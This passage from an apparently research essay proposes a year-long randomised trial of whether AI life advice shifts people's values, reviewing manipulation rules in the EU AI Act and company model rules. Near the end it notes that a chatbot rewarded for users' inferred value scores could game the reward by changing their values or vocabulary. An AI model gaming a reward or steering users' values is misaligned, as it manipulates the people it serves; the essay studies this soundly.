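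The cultural objection is weaker than it looks. Language models tend to reflect American values, so people from other cultures may have the furthest to drift. Meera's parents may not care whether she is being authentic, but they may well mind that she no longer consults them, a loss they would describe in terms of duty or loyalty. The objection is still a good reason for researchers to ask people in each country which changes they would mind, instead of asking everyone about being true to oneself.

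### What the law and AI companies require

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

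A company can break the EU AI Act's ban on subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques without intending to manipulate anyone, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's first draft covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added the other two. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the ban, but Radel-Cormann notes that they are not binding.

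The Act protects decisions, not values, so it probably would not cover most goal drift. If Irene slowly becomes more ambitious but never makes a harmful decision because of it, nobody has broken this rule. A randomised trial could still be useful evidence in a case about harmful decisions, because it can estimate what people would otherwise have decided.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets broader rules for the company's AI model, Claude. Claude may influence people by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and sound arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not use bribery or techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking, partly because a system that talks to so many people could have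 an outsized effect on society.

Anthropic's document for Claude mostly applies a reasons test, with some openness added. It defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", which leaves open what makes the means illegitimate. The definition doesn't mention values, although balanced perspectives would presumably help protect them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document.

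OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". A chatbot could follow that rule and still shift people's values, because a shift doesn't require an agenda. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, models told not to argue for any value still briefly moved people's scores.

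### What a study could record

None of these accounts can be turned entirely into a measurement, but each suggests something that researchers could record.

| Account | What researchers could record | What remains a moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Who raised each topic, and whether the chatbot followed when the user tried to change direction | How much control is enough |
| Freedom to change | Whether people with AI advice take up fewer new goals than the control group | Which missed changes matter |
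| Later endorsement | Whether people would undo the change once they know what the AI did | Whether approval counts if the influence produced it |
| Earlier endorsement | Which values people wanted to matter more or less at the start | When the earlier person knew too little to decide |
| Giving reasons | Whether weak arguments move people as much as good ones | Which considerations are good reasons |
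| Openness | Whether people can say which way the AI pushed them | Whether hidden influence is ever acceptable |
| Authenticity | Whether people who learn of a shift feel that it fits who they are | Whether a poor fit is a wrong if nobody manipulated them |
| Resulting values | Whether people want an abandoned goal again once the obstacle has gone | Which values are bad and which obstacles are unjust |

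Researchers could easily mismeasure whether people later endorse a change in their values. If they ask Irene whether she approves of a one-point rise in her achievement score, that rise may be measurement error. Asking about concrete goals is safer, because she can confirm that she used to want her own pharmacy and now doesn't.

Researchers should also ask everyone, not just people who changed, whether they would undo any change in their priorities over the past year. Asking everyone keeps the benefit of random assignment. Suppose 15% of the whole advice group and 8% of the whole control group say yes. The advice then increased the number of people with regrets by about 7 per 100. This figure would still miss anyone the advice had made content with the change.

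Researchers could test whether an influence works through reasons by randomly varying the quality of the arguments. One group would hear accurate, relevant points in favour of a value, and another would hear flattery and irrelevant points in favour of the same value. If good arguments raised the value's importance rating by 0.20 points and bad ones by 0.18, people were mostly not responding to the quality of the reasons. If bad arguments raised it by only 0.02, people probably were responding to quality. With 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error for the difference between groups is about 0.16 points, so a trial could only just distinguish 0.20 from 0.02. This comparison belongs in a short experiment on low-stakes topics, because it would be wrong to spend months giving people bad reasons to change their lives.

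Testing whether the AI's influence is open takes two measurements. First, researchers can ask participants whether the AI pushed them towards their careers, towards their families or neither way. If only about a third answer correctly, they are doing no better than guessing. Second, researchers can tell a random half of participants in advance which way the AI tends to push. If that half's values shift much less than the other half's, people can defend themselves against influence they know about. If they shift just as much, a warning label would not protect people.

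To find out whether advice keeps people's values from changing, researchers can look at how much the changes in scores vary from person to person. In the invented trial, changes in the control group had a standard deviation of 0.8, and measurement error alone would produce about 0.6. If the figure in the advice group were also about 0.6, almost no one's values there would have changed, apart from any shift the whole group shared. That would be a striking effect, and the average scores might not reveal it.

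The tests can give different results for the same person. Irene might pass the test of self-determination because she chose every topic, and the test of later endorsement because in July she is glad that she changed. She might still fail the test of openness because she does not know that the chatbot pushed her, and the test of earlier endorsement because in January she said she wanted work to matter less. More data about Irene would not settle which test matters most.

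Researchers should say which standards of legitimate influence they will apply, and how they will weigh them, before they see any results. Otherwise they will be tempted to choose a standard that suits their opinion of the outcome. For example, if the advice made people more generous, few would ask whether the AI had been open about its influence.

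## How a year-long trial could be designed

None of the trials described so far combined random assignment, months of AI advice and a measure of values or life goals. Two other trials come closer, in different ways.

In a six-month trial, *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) gave a random half of 1,964 distressed Mexican women free access to a mental health app with an AI chatbot. At the end, the mental health of the women given access was 0.25 standard deviations better than the control group's. The researchers did not measure values or life goals. *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a six-week trial of a well-being app for American students, does not seem to have measured them either.

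The other trial was short but dealt with careers. Soh and colleagues had people reflect on their careers over four days, either with an AI agent or in a written journal, and surveyed them again a month later. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which analyses data from the trial, reports that people who talked to the AI ended the programme less committed to their career plans. They may have given up a plan or just begun to question it.

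| Study | Length | Comparison group | Outcome | Main weakness for studying goal drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | Half an hour | Fixed AI text | Values | Measured values minutes after the chat |
| Teng and colleagues | Five-minute chats, two-week follow-up | Small talk with a chatbot | Moral judgments | First ratings decided which way the chatbot pushed |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 20 minutes, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Chat about hobbies | Following advice, well-being | Did not measure values |
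| Soh and colleagues | Four days of reflection, one-month follow-up | Written journal | Commitment to career plans | Too short for most career changes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Neutral AI | Satisfaction with social life, choice of adviser | Did not measure life goals |
| Fang and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | 28 days | Other topics or ways of chatting | Loneliness, choice of confidant | Kept 39% of those enrolled; no group without AI |
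| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks, follow-up two weeks later | One-day ban | Loneliness, social contact | Removing AI may not undo its effects |
| Angelucci and colleagues | Six months | Delayed access | Mental health | Few still used the app at the end |
| Suh and colleagues | Five weeks, one-year follow-up | Usual AI use | Problematic AI use | Only 114 people |
| Bardi and colleagues' migrants | 18 months | No randomised group | Values | Cannot isolate the cause |

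### A proposal with four groups

The proposed trial would recruit adults who use AI for other tasks but seldom ask it about their lives, and who expect to make a big decision within the year. Starting the trial before the advice begins avoids the main weakness of removal trials. The results might not apply to people who have relied on AI for years. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer.

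A computer would randomly assign each person to one of four groups, or arms, for nine months. Earlier research found meaningful changes in values over periods at least that long. Researchers would then follow everyone for three more months.

| Arm | What people do |
|---|---|
| Usual AI | Discuss their own lives with an ordinary AI assistant for 20 minutes, twice a week |
| Goal-clarifying AI | Do the same with a version that asks what matters to them and never recommends an option |
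| Written reflection | Answer fixed questions about their lives for the same length of time, without AI |
| Reduced use | Keep AI for other tasks and don't ask it for life advice |

People in the written arm would also agree not to ask AI for life advice. Each comparison then answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Usual AI and reduced use | The full effect of AI life advice, compared with whatever people do without it |
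| Usual AI and written reflection | What the AI adds to spending the same time thinking |
| Usual AI and goal-clarifying AI | The effect of the ordinary style of advice, including recommendations |
| Written reflection and reduced use | The effect of regular reflection |

The first comparison estimates the induced shift, so it should be the main one. The goal-clarifying AI isn't a neutral baseline. Chatbots that recommended nothing still briefly shifted people's value scores in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, and Soh and colleagues' AI agent seems to have weakened career commitments.

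A smaller separate trial would be better for testing whether AI advice differs from a person's. Replacing the written questions with human coaches in this trial would take about 20,800 hours of coaching, since 800 people would each have two 20-minute sessions a week for nine months. Coaches also differ from each other.

### What to measure and when

Participants in all four arms would answer surveys just before assignment and three, six, nine and twelve months after it. Researchers would fix the dates in advance and ask everyone to avoid chatbots and written reflection for two days before each survey, so that a recent session doesn't temporarily raise some scores.

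The twelve-month survey, three months after the treatment ends, would show which changes last and could reveal delayed ones. Zhao and colleagues found no difference in feelings of competence and autonomy at the end of their two-week ban, but two weeks later the people who had gone without AI for longer scored higher on both.

Each survey would include the full 57-item PVQ-RR. Testing all 19 values at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive even if the advice did nothing, so researchers should name one main outcome in advance. The personal-focus score is a reasonable choice because the short chatbot experiment gives a specific prediction to test.

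Participants would also list their life goals at the start, at nine months and at twelve months, and report what had happened to their original goals. Coders who didn't know which group each participant was in would sort the goals by the value each one reflects.

To help check the questionnaires against a real choice, researchers could offer everyone a thank-you gift worth £50 at twelve months: a training course, travel to see family or friends, or a donation to charity. If about 30% of the reduced-use arm chose the course, a trial with 800 people per arm could detect a difference of six or seven percentage points between arms. A participant might choose the course because a new job requires it, so the gift is useful only alongside the other measures.

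Finally, two people who know each participant well would rate that person's priorities at the start and at twelve months. Their ratings would help identify response shift, because the raters would not have been discussing what "successful" means with the chatbot.

### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

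The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. The correlation between baseline and final scores is r. A strong correlation helps because researchers can then use baseline scores to predict much of the variation in final scores and remove it from the comparison.

A sensible target is to detect an effect of d = 0.1, about a third of the largest changes among the Polish migrants. Without baseline scores, the trial would need about 1,570 people per arm. Adjusting for baseline scores would reduce this to about 800 per arm if they correlate at 0.7 with final scores. That correlation is realistic, since young adults' values correlated at 0.69 over four years.

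Most existing trials were designed to detect much larger effects. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, and Teng and colleagues calculated that 21 people would be enough for the large effect they expected. Detecting an effect one third as large requires nine times as many people.

The trial must also enrol extra people to allow for dropout:

| Share who finish | Where the figure comes from | People to enrol per arm | All four arms |
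|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | The 28-day OpenAI and MIT trial | 2,070 | 8,280 |
| 82% | The six-month trial in Mexico | 980 | 3,920 |

The true figure would probably lie between these. The 28-day trial excluded people who missed too many daily tasks, but this one would keep surveying people who stopped using the AI. Enrolling more people can't correct the bias from uneven dropout. Angelucci and colleagues had participants sign a pledge to take part before assigning them to groups, and promised the control group the app after six months. This trial could easily do both, but the control group should not get its AI adviser until after the last survey.

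Recruitment would be a large task. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to enrol 625, and Angelucci and colleagues screened 6,690 to enrol 1,964. At those rates, enrolling 3,920 people would mean screening between 13,000 and 50,000.

### When the arms use AI almost equally

These numbers hold only if the arms differ in how much AI advice they get. That difference will shrink if people in the reduced-use arm ask a chatbot about a job offer anyway, or if people in the usual-AI arm lose interest. In the Mexican trial, 82% of the women with access used the app in the first week and about 10% did in the last.

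Suppose the effect is proportional to the difference in use, and eight extra conversations a month produce an effect of 0.1.

| Usual AI, chats a month | Reduced use, chats a month | Difference | Expected effect (d) | People needed per arm at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.10 | 800 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 3,200 |

Halving the difference in use halves the effect, and because the formula divides by d², the trial needs four times as many people. With 39% retention, it would have to enrol about 8,300 people per arm.

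Less use doesn't always mean a proportionally smaller effect. Angelucci and colleagues randomly extended some women's access from three months to six, which raised their use by 39% but brought no further benefit. The women may have learned what they needed in the first few weeks. Similarly, one early conversation with an AI could affect a person's values if its advice leads to a new job.

Researchers can't block AI sites in this trial, because all participants are allowed to use AI for other tasks. They could ask people in all four arms to run a tool that counts requests for life advice in their own chat histories and shares only the totals. Spot checks would also help. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), the five-week experiment that Suh and colleagues later followed up, researchers checked a random 20% of accounts and contacted people who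 had marked a task as complete without following the instructions. All four arms should get reminders equally often, because otherwise they could also differ in how much contact they have with the researchers.

Paying people to comply would be expensive and might affect the results. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered, nine months would cost $1,560 per person, enough to change what some people can afford to do. It would be better to pay everyone the same amount for answering surveys, run an intention-to-treat analysis and then correct for actual use.

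### Models that change during the year

Luettgau and colleagues used a single dated version of GPT-4o in their first trial. Using one version for nine months is harder, because the company may withdraw it or participants may switch to a better model. Researchers could run an openly available model on their own computers, which would keep it unchanged but not stop people from switching.

A compromise is to use a commercial model and update both AI arms on the same day. This keeps the comparison between them fair, although the advice may change partway through the trial. Researchers could measure that change by giving each version the same 100 invented dilemmas. If the old version's advice favours the career option in 40 of them and the new version's in 60, an average over the whole year would combine two rather different treatments.

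Enrolling people gradually over twelve months would help separate the effect of an update from that of time in the trial, because some people would meet the new version in their first month and others in their eighth. It would also spread out seasonal effects. Fang and colleagues noted that holidays or the time of year might explain why loneliness fell during their trial.

Survey questions about AI use can go out of date too. Suh and colleagues asked about five AI platforms in 2024 but 13 in 2025, and changed the answer scale, so they couldn't compare use across the two years. A long trial should keep its original questions even when it adds new ones.

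People can get used to a chatbot supplied for a study, though the arrangement may seem artificial. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, the way they saw it moved closer to the way they saw their own companions. But about a quarter dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked the chatbot.

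### Surveys that make people reflect

The surveys themselves may make participants think about their priorities, since participants rate 57 descriptions five times in a year and also list their life goals. If this affects all four arms equally, it cancels out when the arms are compared. But the surveys could also change how the advice works. For example, after a questionnaire about family and success, Irene might ask the chatbot about those topics.

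To test whether repeated surveys affect the results, researchers could randomly choose half of each arm to skip the three-month and six-month surveys. If the half with more surveys changes more in every arm, the surveys are having an effect. If the gap between usual AI and reduced use is also larger in that half, the surveys are strengthening the effect of the advice. With 800 people per arm, however, the trial could reliably detect this strengthening only if the two gaps differed by about 0.2 standard deviations, twice the effect the trial is designed to find.

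A stricter test would leave out the baseline survey for some people, but those people would then contribute less information to the main comparison.

Participants might also guess what the researchers expect. Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset of women the study's main hypothesis and found that this did not increase the estimated effects. A year-long trial could run the same check shortly before the last survey.

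### Individual differences and convergence

The trial should also compare subgroups, because averages can hide opposite changes. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn that poorly designed subgroup analyses can produce unreliable findings, so researchers should choose a few subgroups before the trial starts. The most useful split is probably between people who initially lean towards personal values and those who lean towards social ones.

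Researchers can also look for a wider spread of changes in the AI arms, but this test is much less sensitive than comparing average changes. With 800 people per arm, the trial could detect a difference of about 10% between two arms' standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7 over time, changes in the reduced-use arm have a standard deviation of about 0.62. The advice would then have to push half the people up and half down by about 0.3 points for the trial to detect the effect. If everyone moved the same way, a shift of 0.08 points would be enough.

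People could converge, or become more alike, if millions of them get similar advice. One sign would be a smaller spread of final scores in the AI arms. Researchers should also check whether people's rankings of values become more similar.

Researchers could also use the listed goals to calculate the probability that two people picked at random from the same arm have their most important goals in the same category. If the goals divide evenly among five categories, the probability is 20%. If advice raises career goals to 40% and leaves 15% in each of the other four categories, the probability becomes 0.40² + 4 × 0.15² = 25%. A rise only in the AI arms would suggest that the advice was narrowing what people aim for.

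None of these tests can measure how much the advice changed Irene. Doctors sometimes start and stop a treatment repeatedly to see how one patient responds, but that works only if the effect disappears each time the treatment stops, and a lasting change in values would not disappear.

### Consent, debriefing and stopping rules

Participants in *Deflecting the Value Compass* learned only afterwards that the study was about changes in their values, and could then withdraw their data. That is easier to defend for a half-hour session about strangers' problems than for nine months of advice about people's own lives. The consent form for the longer trial should say that the study compares ways of thinking through life decisions and that any of them might change what people care about. It doesn't need to say which direction of change the researchers expect.

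Participants should confirm their consent at six months, because someone whose priorities have changed may no longer want what they agreed to at the start. Suh and colleagues asked for fresh consent before their one-year follow-up, and for permission to link the new answers to the old ones. Friends who provide ratings need to give their own consent. Partners and relatives who appear in the conversations can't consent, which is a good reason to delete names and limit who can read the transcripts.

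After the last survey, researchers should tell everyone which arm they were in and what the AI's instructions were. Participants should hear the overall results later, and those troubled by a change in their priorities could talk to a trained person. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data. If people who changed a lot withdraw more often, the results will be biased, so researchers should report withdrawals for each arm. Debriefing can't give Irene her old job back, so no arm should use an AI that secretly promotes particular values.

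Harmful advice is also more likely over many conversations than in one. Luettgau and colleagues used a second AI model to check every reply and replace potentially harmful ones. Without this filter, 22 of their 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply in a 20-minute conversation. At that rate, about half of the people in the AI arms would see one over 78 conversations. A year-long trial would need a similar filter, along with staff who can respond quickly when someone appears to be in danger.

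An independent board should monitor the results and could stop an arm if, for example, severe depression became five percentage points more common there than in the reduced-use arm. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the arms don't differ, three evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold have about an 11% chance of producing at least one, so the board should use a stricter threshold at each check. A change in average values shouldn't stop the trial by itself, since the trial is meant to measure such changes and they may not be harmful.

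### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| All four arms change by the same amount | Ordinary drift, or an effect of the surveys; no detectable average effect of AI advice |
| Usual AI, goal-clarifying AI and written reflection all differ equally from reduced use | Regular reflection changes values, with or without AI |
| Both AI arms differ equally from the other two | Talking to an AI matters, whether or not it recommends anything |
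| Only the usual-AI arm differs | The ordinary style of advice causes the shift |
| The usual-AI arm differs at nine months but not at twelve | The effect fades once the advice stops |
| The usual-AI arm differs only at twelve months | A delayed effect, perhaps through a new job |
| Life goals differ but values don't | People found new ways to pursue the same values |
| Questionnaires differ, but friends' ratings and real choices don't | Response shift or politeness is a likely explanation, though friends may miss a real change |
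| Averages match, but changes vary more in the usual-AI arm | The advice pushed people in different directions |
| Averages match, but final scores and goals vary less in the AI arms | The advice made people more alike |
| No difference in values, and little difference in AI use | The trial can't answer the question |

Chance alone can produce several of these patterns. For example, an effect that is statistically significant at nine months but not at twelve may have barely changed, so researchers need to test the change between the two directly. A null result would be informative only if the arms used AI very differently. With 800 people per arm and an estimate of exactly zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.07 to 0.07 standard deviations, which would rule out all but very small average shifts.

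Researchers would judge whether a shift was legitimate by the standards they chose beforehand.

### Other proposals for long-term measurement

Researchers agree that testing single conversations isn't enough but disagree about what should replace it. Mitchell and colleagues want language-technology researchers to estimate people's psychological traits directly from their conversations. They would also use simulated users to explore harms that would be unethical to test on real people. AI companies could then use the long-term measures as rewards or limits when training their models.

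Li and colleagues put more weight on evidence from people. They accept using simulated users to test how a chatbot behaves over many sessions, but argue that simulated distress or dependence doesn't show that real people would be affected. They also warn that looking for gradual harm could become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and would collect only the information the test requires.

The two proposals overlap more than this suggests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that scores inferred from text are weak approximations, that simulations become unrealistic over long periods, and that monitoring needs privacy protection. The main disagreement is over whether such measures are good enough to start building into AI systems. The case for waiting is stronger for measures of values. If a company rewarded a chatbot for improving users' inferred value scores, the chatbot could earn the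 reward by changing people's values, or just their vocabulary. It would be safer to use these measures only to check models that are already trained.

Waiting also has a drawback, because a company may replace a model before a year-long trial of it ends. Li and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the product, with more testing for a permanent personal adviser than for a single-task tool, and trying reversible safeguards in the meantime. Later trials of new models could last only three months if the differences between arms at that point predicted those at twelve months. One four-arm trial would not be enough to establish this, so researchers would first have to repeat the comparison with several models.
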